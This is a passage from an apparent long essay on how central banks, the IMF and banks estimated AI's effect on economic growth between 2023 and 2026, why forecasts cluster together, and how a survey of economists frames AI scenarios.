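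He had discussed the path to such an economy at the Bank of Finland in March. *Monetary Policy in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Juselius, 2026) describes a take-off in which labour becomes cheaper relative to other things and consumer goods become more expensive, as resources move into computing and robots. If wages and prices adjust too slowly, workers lose their jobs and production of consumer goods falls. A central bank could then face a slump in one part of the economy during a boom in another. The BIS bulletin on AI leaves out automated research, but Mikael Juselius, who works at the BIS, has helped to study a take-off.

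Central bankers in Asia have heard a milder version. *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy*, a blog post from the regional training centre SEACEN, describes an April 2026 course where the economist Ceyhun Elgin proposed three scenarios. In one, called "Transformative AI", thinking becomes abundant and central banks have to revise their models. Elgin recommended making such scenarios a regular part of policy discussions.

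By July, the subject was being discussed at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra. The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) calls AI's "excessive success" the ultimate risk because it could undermine the world economy.

### Numbers, odds and forecasts

| Document | Type of publication | Growth rate in the extreme case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
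| Korinek, December 2023 | Outside economist's article in the IMF's magazine | None in the text; a chart shows output | More than 10 percent for each scenario |
| Barr, February 2025 | Speech | None | None |
| Wynne and Derr, June 2025 | Blog post by Dallas Fed staff | None | None; they give the extremes little weight |
| Barr, February 2026 | Speech | None; he calls it "unprecedented" | None; he finds gradual adoption more consistent with the evidence |
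| Barhoumi and colleagues, April 2026 | IMF staff note on a workshop | None | None |
| SEACEN, April 2026 | Blog post on a training course | None | None |
| Korinek, June 2026 | Guest lecture at the Bank of England | None; a formula for r* | None |

Korinek wrote two of the seven and helped organise the workshop behind a third, and Barr cited his work in a footnote to the 2025 speech. The list is therefore weaker evidence of a change in official thinking than its length suggests, because part of it reflects the IMF and the Bank of England turning to the same economist. Still, their invitations to him mean that official forecasters have had access to the argument for explosive growth since at least 2023.

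None of these documents reports a change to a growth forecast. Barr came closest in his 2026 speech, when he mentioned that he had modestly raised his own estimate of r* the year before because productivity was growing faster. But he attributed the faster growth mainly to labour shortages after the pandemic and a wave of new businesses, and thought AI had played a small part at most. The Federal Reserve's median estimate of longer-run growth rose a month after the speech, but nothing in the projections connects the rise to the speech.

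At the IMF, the forecasts and the workshop continued to use very different assumptions. The July forecast, published three months after the Note, added no future productivity gains from AI. In October, the IMF's scenario for a productivity boom raised world TFP by 0.8 percent over ten years. The workshop had assumed that machines would learn to do most human work in that time.

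## How the estimates changed from 2023 to 2026

The gap between the IMF's workshop and its forecasts matters more because it is not narrowing. Most estimates published in 2026 are lower than the first prominent one, which Goldman Sachs published in March 2023.

The table lists the main estimates in order. Many of the earlier rows, including one by Antonin Bergeaud and colleagues for the European Central Bank (ECB), come from Cunningham's compilation. The April 2026 row is a range that Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, gave to reporters, according to Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). The last column converts everything to TFP growth by taking two-thirds of any figure for labour productivity or GDP. This conversion is roughly right if capital earns a third of income and investment has had time to respond.

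| Date | Estimate | Economy | Measure | Published figure (pp a year) | As TFP growth (pp a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Goldman Sachs | US | Labour productivity | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| May 2024 | BIS, assumption for a simulation | Model economy | TFP | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Late 2024 | OECD | US | TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| March 2025 | ECB | Euro area | TFP | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| April 2025 | IMF paper on Europe | Europe | TFP | 0.2 | 0.2 |
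| 2025 | IMF, Cerutti and colleagues | US | TFP | 0.15 to 0.4 | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| 2025 | IMF, Cerutti and colleagues | World | TFP | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| June 2025 | OECD | US and UK | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| September 2025 | Penn Wharton | US | TFP | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| January 2026 | IMF outlook | World | GDP | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Early 2026 | CBO | US | Productivity | 0.1 | 0.1 |
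| April 2026 | IMF chief economist | World | Productivity | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| June 2026 | World Bank, midpoint of studies | Mostly US | TFP | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| July 2026 | Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS, median of studies | Mixed | TFP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| October 2026 | IMF, productivity boom scenario | World | TFP | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| October 2026 | IMF managing director | World | GDP | 0.5 | 0.3 |

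Estimates for the world tend to be lower than those for the United States, because poorer countries have fewer jobs that AI can help with. The rows for a single economy therefore best show how opinion changed.

### New inputs to the same method

The estimates in the last column fall from 1.0 or more to mostly 0.5 or less, mainly because different economists were publishing them. No institution in the table halved its own estimate. When BIS economists chose 1.5 points for their simulation in May 2024, they relied on Goldman Sachs and on Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, and said the available estimates ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Over the next two years, economists at official institutions published their own estimates, many using Acemoglu's framework, and nearly all were lower.

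In July 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues reported a median of about 0.5 points, the bottom of the range the BIS had given in 2024. The earlier figure was an assumption and the later one summarises other people's work, so the change is not a downgrade by the BIS. The World Bank's midpoint of 0.6 is close to the BIS median, but both summarise much the same literature, so their agreement is little extra evidence.

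Some of the differences between estimates come from choices unrelated to AI. The IMF paper on Europe used almost the same figures for exposure, adoption and cost savings as Acemoglu. Its annual figure is nearly three times his, largely because it spreads the gain over five years instead of ten, which alone doubles the annual rate.

The ECB estimate also follows Acemoglu. Bergeaud and colleagues had GPT-4 rate almost 17,000 tasks and estimated that AI would add about 0.35 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the euro area. They then lowered the figure to 0.29 because some countries are less prepared to use AI. Euro area TFP had grown by only 0.5 percent a year over the previous decade, so even the lower figure would raise its growth rate by more than half.

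Penn Wharton assumed that the labour saved on each task would rise from about 25 percent to 40 percent over the coming decades, which allows for some improvement in AI. It still estimated a gain of 0.15 percentage points a year, partly because it kept Acemoglu's 23 percent adoption rate.

The OECD made the clearest upward revision. In June 2025, it raised the top of its range for the United States from 0.6 to almost 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth. It used the same calculation with different exposure and adoption figures. The top figure in its economists' 2026 article is still 0.9.

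### Forecasts raised by AI investment

Short-term forecasts changed for a different reason. Companies spent so much on chips and data centres that forecasters had to raise their growth figures whatever they thought about productivity. The effect is hard to see in the IMF's forecasts for the world:

| Published | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| January 2026 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
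| April 2026 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| July 2026 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| October 2026 | 3.1% | 3.4% |

The increase in January was partly due to AI. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) lists technology investment first among the forces supporting growth, and estimates that technology spending added about 0.3 percentage points to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. After war broke out in the Middle East, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) reversed the whole increase. The forecast fell again in July, as the war offset part of the boost from AI, according to Nukta's *Middle East war offsets AI gains as IMF sees slower global growth*. The forecast for 2026 was back at 3.1 percent after a year of record AI spending.

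So AI investment mattered more than the totals show. Georgieva estimates that the boom could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in Asia's advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in its emerging ones, according to Geo News' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026). Aldasoro and colleagues find that investment was an important reason forecasters raised their 2026 figures for several countries between October 2025 and June 2026. The IMF raised its forecast for US growth in 2027 from 2.0 percent in January to 2.3 percent in October, according to Kurtenbach.

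Goldman Sachs put the effect on the United States much lower. In November 2026, a team led by Jan Hatzius, who also led the 2023 report, estimated that AI spending of about $600 billion a year was adding only 0.1 percentage points to US growth. *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (方, 2026) reports that the effect is small mainly because most of the money is spent on imported chips and servers. The team expects the boost to peak around the turn of 2027 and then fade.

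Goldman Sachs's estimates of 1.5 points in 2023 and 0.1 in 2026 measure different things. The 2023 figure is for productivity in the decade after half of businesses have adopted AI, while the 2026 figure covers what companies are currently spending to build it. The lower figure is therefore not a cut to the earlier estimate, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

Goldman's general outlook hardly changed. It expects world growth of 2.7 percent in 2026 and 2.8 percent in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sees Global Economic Growth Reaching 2.8% in 2027* (2026). It forecasts US growth of 2.4 percent in 2027, with AI as the main driver of business investment, according to *高盛2027年经济展望* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

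Investment alone would not take growth out of the historical band, even if the industry's plans came true. Aldasoro and colleagues cite an industry expectation that worldwide AI investment will rise from $500 billion a year to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030. Annual investment would then rise by roughly $600 billion to $900 billion each year. In a world economy of somewhat more than $100 trillion, that would directly add about 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. The addition would be smaller if AI crowded out other investment or if part of the rise came from higher prices, and it would stop once spending levelled off.

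### Signs of a changed long-run view

It is much harder to find an institution that raised its estimate because it expected AI to do more in the long run than it had previously thought. The IMF published a growth range in January 2026 and, three months later, repeated its summary of the possible gains from AI almost word for word.

The range Gourinchas gave that April, 0.1 to 0.4 points, may not be a cut from January's 0.1 to 0.8, because his was for productivity growth and January's was for GDP growth. If he meant TFP, his range would correspond to 0.15 to 0.6 points of GDP growth. He also mentioned that some projections were higher. Georgieva's half a point in October is close to the middle of January's range. Before any of these, in October 2025, Gourinchas had not given a separate figure for AI. Axios' *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth* (2025) quotes him saying that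 AI, lower tariffs and less uncertainty could together raise world output by about 1 percent in the near term.

The Federal Reserve's median estimate of longer-run growth rose by 0.2 percentage points in March 2026. This is the most likely case of a real change of view, though AI may not have been the reason.

In June 2026, the World Bank's economists still cited Goldman Sachs' 2023 figure as an example of an optimistic estimate.

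Nearly all the change in the ten-year estimates therefore comes from new authors and new inputs. AI investment accounts for a good part of the changes to forecasts for 2026 and 2027, usually a few tenths of a percentage point and up to a full point in parts of Asia, though the war's effects make much of this hard to see. Changed beliefs about AI's long-run effect account for between zero and the Federal Reserve's 0.2 points.

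### What officials said in 2026

Officials changed their language more than their estimates. In an IMF Note, Barhoumi and colleagues ask policymakers to treat AI as a "macro-critical transition" instead of a standard technology shock. But the IMF's own estimate at the workshop behind the Note was that AI would raise world GDP by at most just under 4 percent over ten years, about what an ordinary technology shock might produce.

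Georgieva's "slow moving tsunami" is more consistent with her forecast than it sounds. She was speaking about jobs, and her 40 percent includes jobs that AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates. IMF economists had already estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, with 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging ones and 26 percent in low-income countries.

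An extra half a percentage point of growth a year raises world output by about 5 percent in a decade. If the affected jobs produce 40 percent of output, they would each produce on average 12 or 13 percent more by the end of the decade, or a little over 1 percent more each year. That is a small gain for a technology that affects two in five jobs. The change could still be painful, because the average could combine large gains for some workers with the loss of other jobs altogether.

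Georgieva also warned in October that people tend to overestimate what a new technology will do at first and underestimate what it will do later, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026). She worried that investors would pull out if AI failed to raise productivity immediately. Her half-point figure covers the next decade, so it could be consistent with much larger gains after that, but she gave no figure for them.

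Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, went further in July, when he told Congress that AI was "perhaps the most significant change in our economy in my adult lifetime", FedScoop reported. In Bangkok in October, he made a similar remark about the US and world economies, according to *USA's centralbankchef* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T.

Warsh's adult lifetime includes the personal computer and the internet. The World Bank puts their contribution at about 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth a year, the same as the BIS median for AI. If he was talking about productivity, he must think that median is too low. He could also have meant the effect on jobs or financial markets, where AI might matter more than computers did without raising output any faster.

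In August, Warsh said that the "potential for substantially higher growth is on the rise", according to Fox Business' *Warsh says Fed's main focus should be on prices*. In November, he described the research channel, telling a Federal Reserve conference in San Francisco that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and that growth could then stay well above its long-run average (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

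Most institutional estimates leave out that mechanism, but Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh now talks about it. He did not say how fast growth could be, and "well above" the long-run average of about 2 percent could mean 3 percent or 30. He presented faster growth as one of three possibilities. In another, growth is also above average but displaced workers push up unemployment, and in the third, investors are disappointed and share prices fall. He called these illustrations, not forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

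The Federal Reserve's September projections show little of this optimism. They have US growth slowing from 2.4 percent in 2027 to 2.2 percent in 2028, though Warsh's own figures could be higher.

Banks have the same gap between what their leaders say and what their economists publish. David Solomon, Goldman Sachs' chief executive, said in September that the US economy could grow faster over the next five to ten years as more companies use AI, according to 东方财富网's *高盛CEO：AI应用将显著提高生产力 美经济增长未来5-10年更高速！* (2026). Two months later, Goldman's economists forecast growth of 2.4 percent.

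### Whether the estimates kept up with AI

AI improved enormously over the same period. Goldman Sachs and the BIS both noted in early papers that the computing power used to train leading models was doubling about every six months. At that pace, it would have grown about a hundredfold between Goldman Sachs' report of March 2023 and the BIS bulletin of July 2026. Prices also fell, by more than 99 percent for some leading models, according to Barhoumi and colleagues. In 2026, AI began to solve large numbers of open problems in mathematics, which no model could do in 2023.

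Computing power and prices do not directly measure economic usefulness, and mathematics suits AI unusually well. Even so, all three improved substantially while the typical growth estimate drifted down.

The fall in prices should have raised the share of exposed tasks that firms can automate at a profit, yet Penn Wharton left that share at 23 percent, and the OECD left its gain per task at 30 percent. Even if firms could profitably automate every exposed task instead of 23 percent of them, Acemoglu's ten-year total would rise only from 0.7 to about 3 percent, or 0.3 percentage points a year.

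Forecasters can fairly argue that better AI raises output only when people use it. Gourinchas said in April 2026 that he was impressed by the progress but did not yet see gains in the economic data. Aldasoro and colleagues found that countries better prepared for AI in 2023 had faster productivity growth over the next two years. This is weak evidence that AI was the cause, because well-prepared countries differ from others in many ways.

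A ten-year forecast should also have allowed for some progress from the start. If it did, only faster progress than expected is a reason to raise it. Officials agree that progress has been faster. Warsh said so in August, and Barhoumi and colleagues write of "faster-than-expected technological progress". They add that some people in the technology industry now consider it conservative to expect artificial general intelligence in eight to ten years. An institution that accepts that progress has been faster but leaves its estimate unchanged needs an offsetting reason, such as slower adoption than it had expected.

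Goldman Sachs' 2023 report gives a rough idea of how large a revision might be. Its estimate of the gain in labour productivity growth almost doubles, from 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points a year, if AI can do tasks up to difficulty level 6 instead of 4. An AI system that proves open mathematical theorems is well past level 4 in at least some of the report's 13 kinds of work, though not in all of them. A forecaster who made the full revision would expect US growth of just under 5 percent a year, the top of the historical band.

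## Incentives that keep forecasts close together

A forecaster who raised an estimate that far in 2026 would have stood almost alone. If growth then stayed at 2 percent, people would remember that forecaster's mistake, whereas a forecaster who missed an acceleration would have made the same mistake as most of the profession. Economists have studied such incentives since the 1980s. In some of their theories the incentives make forecasts more alike, and in others they make forecasts differ more.

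### Copying to protect a reputation

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, used a theoretical model to show that managers can protect their reputations by copying other managers and ignoring what they know. In the model, two managers decide, one after the other, whether to invest. Some managers have real insight and others are guessing, but nobody knows which are which, including the managers. Employers judge them by what they decided and how it turned out. Managers with insight tend to see the same evidence, so they also tend to make the same mistakes. A manager who makes a mistake is therefore less likely to look like a guesser if the other manager made it too.

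Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, found that copying can arise even if competent people's mistakes are unrelated. Their reasoning is easy to apply to AI. Suppose everyone starts with a 60 percent chance that growth will stay ordinary and a 40 percent chance that it will explode, and that each forecaster's own analysis is right 70 percent of the time. Anna's analysis points to ordinary growth, and she publishes that. The chance of ordinary growth is now:

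0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.78

Anna has forecast ordinary growth, but Ben's analysis points to explosive growth. When he combines his analysis with her forecast, ordinary growth is still 60 percent likely, so he publishes ordinary growth too. Readers learn nothing from his forecast. Everyone who publishes after him faces the same choice, so ten matching forecasts could reflect only one person's analysis.

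If explosive growth started at 10 percent instead of 40, even Anna would predict ordinary growth whatever her analysis showed.

Ben would do the same if he cared only about being right. Economists call this statistical herding, and in a case this simple it produces the same forecasts as concern for reputation. But an honest Ben could also report that his analysis had raised the chance of explosive growth from 22 to 40 percent, which a single published growth rate doesn't show.

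Most forecasters choose a number, not one of two outcomes. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, write the forecast as:

forecast = (1 − α) × what everyone already expects + α × the forecaster's own analysis

An honest forecaster sets α, the weight on their own analysis, according to how reliable that analysis is. For forecasts of US growth one year ahead, the estimated honest α is about 0.13. If everyone expects 2 percent growth and a forecaster's analysis points to 10 percent, the honest forecast is 2 + 0.13 × 8, or about 3 percent.

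Readers who know this can work backwards from the published 3 percent to the 10 percent in the forecaster's analysis. If growth then turns out to be 3 percent, the forecast will be exactly right, but the analysis behind it will look far off. Publishing 2.1 percent would have made the forecaster seem better informed, because readers would have traced it back to an analysis of 3 percent. Once readers expect forecasters to adjust their numbers this way, they can trust the direction of a forecast but not its size. The IMF's outlook gives little more than a direction on AI when it lists faster adoption as a risk that could raise growth without giving a probability. Its staff may have other reasons for leaving the probability out.

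Ten-year forecasts give forecasters more reason to herd. Marinovic and colleagues review research on stock analysts, which finds that herding increases with uncertainty and with how far ahead the analysts forecast. They also note that forecasters who cared only about their reputations would repeat the common view if nobody ever saw the outcome. Many people who forecast AI's effect on growth in 2036 will have changed jobs or retired before the outcome is known.

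### Standing out for publicity

Other forecasters gain from disagreeing with their peers. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters whose employers pay them for accuracy and publicity. In the model, the forecaster who gets next year's number right wins the publicity but shares it with anyone else who predicted the same number.

Forecasters rewarded only for accuracy would all publish the average expected outcome. If they were rewarded only for publicity, their forecasts would spread out until the share of forecasters predicting each outcome matched its probability. With 100 forecasters and a 2 percent chance of explosive growth, two would predict it, because a third could expect more publicity from an outcome that fewer forecasters had chosen relative to its probability.

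When both count, the number of forecasters who choose a given growth rate is proportional to:

probability of that rate / (k + r × d²)

Here d is the distance from average expected growth, r measures how much employers value accuracy relative to publicity, and k depends on pay. If r equals k, a forecast one percentage point from the average is half as common, relative to its probability, as a forecast at the average. On the same measure, a forecast of 30 percent when the average is 3 percent is 1/730 as common (1 + 27² = 730). A moderate concern for accuracy would therefore be enough to remove explosive growth from a survey of a few dozen firms, even if every forecaster thought it had a real chance of happening.

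Laster and his co-authors tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US growth from the *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who need publicity most, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points. Industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, differed by only 0.37 points. Banks also stayed close to the average, while securities firms strayed further. Departing from the average usually made forecasts less accurate, and the average beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records. The pattern fits the theory, but independent forecasters may also have differed more because they had less data or used more unusual methods.

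Reputation also seems to affect forecasters differently over a career. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) found that forecasters become more radical and less accurate as they age and become better established. *The Numbers Game* (University of Chicago Magazine, 1996) reports that Lamont used forecasts by 118 economists in *Business Week* from 1971 to 1992. Every ten years of experience moved their growth forecasts another 0.22 percentage points from the average. The effect was strongest among 11 economists who had founded firms named after themselves.

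Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on a different survey and got a contradictory result. The Philadelphia Fed runs that survey and keeps forecasters' names secret, so nobody can use it to win publicity. Anonymity would explain the contradiction, but Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous survey were even more spread out than those in the *Business Week* survey. If publicity were the main reason forecasters disagree, the anonymous forecasts should have been closer together.

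The same researchers also measured how far forecasters in *Business Week* departed from honest forecasts between 1972 and 2004. The forecasters gave their own analysis a weight of 0.27, twice what an honest forecast would give it. In the earlier example, they would have published 4.2 percent instead of 3 percent. This is evidence against herding, but overconfident forecasters would also give their own analysis too much weight, even if they weren't seeking publicity.

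The evidence also concerns one-year forecasts, for which newspapers and magazines name a winner every year. Nobody gives an annual prize for the best estimate of AI's effect by 2036. A bank can still get attention on the day it publishes a bold number, even if the number proves wrong. Laster and colleagues call this the Rolodex hypothesis, after the card files in which journalists kept the phone numbers of consistently optimistic or pessimistic forecasters.

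### Revising in small steps

Forecasters who know they should change a number may still change it slowly. If a forecast already uses all available information, one revision should not help predict the next. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to be in the same direction as the ones before them.

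In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 forecast revisions made between 1978 and 1982. They found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as if they disliked the look of large, rapid changes. An institution that behaved this way might conclude that AI would add two percentage points to growth but raise its forecast by only half a point a year, taking four years to publish its full estimate.

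Smooth revisions can also arise without any incentive to smooth them. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) found that individual forecasters typically overreact to news, while their average forecast underreacts. This can happen when forecasters notice different news, because the average doesn't fully reflect a piece of news until all of them have noticed it. Official forecasts combine the work of many people, so they could lag in the same way.

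The IMF raised its forecast of world growth in 2026, then cut it twice, then raised it again, so its revisions do not form a run of small steps in one direction. But four revisions during a war are far too few to test whether forecasters move in such steps. That test is not yet possible for forecasts of AI's long-run effect, because few institutions have published even two comparable estimates.

### What each institution has to lose

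An unusual forecast at the IMF needs the agreement of many people. As of 2014, the research department coordinated the forecast, and staff from the country and specialist departments met in a committee to compare their views, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The WEO Forecasting Process*. An economist who added two percentage points of growth from AI to one country's forecast would have to convince colleagues who had added nothing for its trading partners.

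The IMF's Executive Directors, who represent its member governments, then discuss the report. They discussed the October 2026 edition on 28 September. In it, staff acknowledge the directors' comments and suggestions but do not say whether any forecast changed as a result. The evaluation office judged the methods well structured and found that most country officials trusted them, although some thought the process lacked transparency.

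The strongest evidence that conformity has distorted the IMF's work comes from the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2011 evaluation, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office partly blamed "a high degree of groupthink" for the IMF's failure to see the danger. The evaluators described a close group of macroeconomists who believed that crises were unlikely in advanced economies and that markets would mostly discipline themselves. According to an account of the evaluation on the economics website VoxEU, managers discouraged dissent, and staff feared that contradicting the authorities of large member countries would hurt their careers.

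IMF staff disputed part of this in their reply (IMF 2011), saying that they had named many of the weaknesses behind the crisis but had misjudged how much these mattered. Staff could be making the same honest mistake about AI, since they mention faster growth as a possibility but give it little weight. Fear of offending governments is a less convincing explanation this time. Staff criticise a country's regulators when they warn about its banks, but they can forecast very fast growth without criticising anyone. Groupthink can occur without that fear, and most people who write growth forecasts are still macroeconomists with similar training.

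Central banks have to consider how their forecasts will affect markets. If investors believed a Federal Reserve projection of 5 percent long-run growth, long-term interest rates could rise that day. Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS warn that a central bank may keep interest rates too low and let inflation rise if it expects too much extra supply from AI, or hold the economy back unnecessarily if it expects too little. They suggest moving gradually and waiting for data, which is sensible for setting interest rates but also favours forecasts close to past growth rates.

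The Federal Reserve's growth forecasts have sometimes been too high. Institutional Investor's *For the Federal Reserve, the Economic Glass Is Half Full* reported in 2015 that Fed officials had been more optimistic than private economists and had been wrong, partly because productivity grew so little. Officials who remember this have an honest reason to doubt the next promised productivity boom.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has to defend its numbers to legislators with opposing interests. Those who favour tax cuts or new spending benefit from a high growth forecast, and those who want to reduce the deficit benefit from a low one. CBO can answer both more easily if its figure is close to what other forecasters expect. Forecasting too much growth is also riskier for CBO than forecasting too little. If growth is slower than projected, Congress may already have committed revenue that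 never arrives, whereas few people complain when debt turns out lower than expected. This account of CBO's incentives is plausible, but the studies of herding don't test it directly. Laster and his co-authors put CBO in a mixed category with insurers and trade associations.

Investment banks sell research to clients such as fund managers, whose investors compare them with a stock or bond index. A manager who bet on explosive growth would have to hold a portfolio very different from the index and might trail it for years before being proved right. Fund managers therefore have more use for a forecast of the next few quarters than for one that would require them to rebuild their portfolios.

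Banks also have reasons to publish unusually high forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues cite research showing that optimistic stock analysts do better in their careers than equally accurate pessimists, partly because optimism helps bring in trading and investment-banking business. A bank that sells bonds for companies building data centres could benefit from a large AI forecast. Goldman Sachs' 2023 estimate, one of the highest from any institution, fits this explanation, but its low November 2026 estimate of AI spending's contribution to US growth does not. Laster and colleagues also found little sign that growth forecasts favoured the forecaster's own industry.

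### A few studies behind many figures

Forecasts can also agree because they draw on the same sources, even if no forecaster worries about reputation. For example, the World Bank's midpoint and the BIS median summarise earlier studies, although they look like new official judgements, and many of those studies share inputs.

| Original source | Forecasts and analyses that use it |
|---|---|
| O*NET, the database of US occupations | Goldman Sachs' exposure estimate; Eloundou's ratings of tasks, which Acemoglu uses |
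| The 23 percent adoption rate from computer vision | Acemoglu; Penn Wharton; the IMF paper on Europe; the OECD's low case |
| Goldman Sachs' 2023 report | The BIS simulation of 2024; the World Bank's example of an optimistic estimate; the Dallas Fed's modest path |
| Exposure and preparedness data from Mauro Cazzaniga and co-authors at the IMF (2024) | Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF; the World Bank; Aldasoro and colleagues (preparedness only) |

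The Cazzaniga data are especially widely used. World Bank economists use them to show what share of jobs is exposed to AI in each group of countries and how prepared each group is. BIS economists sort countries by the same preparedness index when they compare investment, productivity and unemployment. Georgieva's figure of 40 percent of jobs also matches the Cazzaniga paper's worldwide figure.

The exposure scores in that paper build on work by Edward Felten and co-authors, who matched uses of AI to the human abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. So although the IMF, Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu disagree about a great deal, they all start from O*NET's description of American jobs. If that description leaves out the work AI will change most, their estimates will all be wrong.

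A standard formula shows how much this overlap matters. If the errors in n estimates have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with one another, the estimates contain as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If the errors in the twelve lower estimates in Cunningham's table had a correlation of 0.5, the twelve together would provide only as much information as about 1.8 independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.2, they would provide as much as almost four. Nobody has measured the correlation, but twelve similar numbers are much weaker evidence than they appear.

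Summarising the literature by its median also removes its extremes. Raising the two highest figures in Cunningham's table by any amount would not change the median. An institution that uses the median therefore adopts the majority's view of explosive growth without having to examine it.

Sharing data is good, normal practice, and it saves each central bank from rating thousands of tasks from scratch. But readers are mistaken when they count each new report based on the same data as independent support for the earlier ones.

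### How to tell incentives from honest belief

IMF and BIS economists have more freedom than the account above might suggest. The BIS bulletin carries a notice that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily of the BIS. Even the *World Economic Outlook* presents the views of IMF staff, not those of the Executive Directors. Dallas Fed economists used similar freedom to plot a line showing infinite growth. But none of the official documents that describe explosive growth gives both a growth rate and a probability for it. Either their authors thought it too unlikely to quantify, or they expected numbers to cause trouble that a description would not.

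Researchers could distinguish these explanations in several ways:

| Comparison | Result if incentives pull forecasts together | Result if forecasts are honest | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's named and anonymous forecasts | The anonymous one is further from the average | The two match | The anonymous US survey is more spread out, but Marinovic and colleagues had not matched individuals |
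| Forecasts above the average and what then happens | Growth tends to be even higher than forecast | No pattern | *Business Week* forecasters erred the other way, by exaggerating |
| Model results before and after staff add judgement | Judgement moves them towards the common view | Judgement moves them either way and reduces errors | Judgement increased long-run errors in Sweden's inflation forecasts |
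| Drafts before and after review | Reviewers mostly remove unusual numbers | Changes go in both directions | The IMF publishes only the final version |

*Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter, describes an evaluation of the Swedish central bank's forecasts. Inflation in 2025 was higher than the bank had predicted, and the error grew with the length of the forecast. The bank's models had less of this long-run bias before staff adjusted them, so the evaluators recommended relying more on the models for distant years. The evaluation doesn't show why staff judgement went wrong, since the staff could have been sincerely mistaken. Its recommendation would also be a poor guide to forecasting the effects of AI, because central banks' models have no way to produce explosive growth.

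Marinovic and colleagues report that many forecasters seem to send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. Matching named and anonymous forecasts could therefore mean that a forecaster was honest in both or reused the number to save time.

Asking for a probability would avoid this problem, because most institutions haven't published one that economists could copy. Researchers could ask economists at the IMF, the central banks and Goldman Sachs for the chance that world growth will reach 30 percent in the 2030s, with some answering under their own names and others anonymously. If both groups gave answers near zero, incentives would explain little of what they publish. If only the anonymous group gave 5 or 10 percent, concern for reputation would explain much of it. If both groups gave 5 or 10 percent, the explanation would probably be the convention of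 publishing only the most likely path. Existing surveys of economists' personal views partly answer this question.

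## What economists forecast when they speak for themselves

Economists who answer a survey as individuals have no employer's reputation to protect. If institutional caution were the main reason official forecasts leave out explosive growth, these economists' personal forecasts should be far higher. The most detailed test so far is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Chicago Fed and several universities. Its co-authors include Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, who have worked on models of explosive growth, so the study is unlikely to be biased against the idea.

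### Who answered and what they forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the US public. Most of the economists study growth and technology, and about a third study AI. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers paid economists and AI specialists $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best reasoning. The paper identifies respondents only by group, so concern for reputation should have had little effect on their answers.

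Respondents forecast US growth for two periods, 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They gave the growth they actually expected, and then the growth they would expect under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult research problems.
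- In the *moderate* scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances with human assistants, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the *rapid* scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days and can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can do plumbing repairs in any home and the most demanding factory work.

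An ability counted only if AI was as reliable as a professional and cost no more. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation or slow adoption could delay its use.

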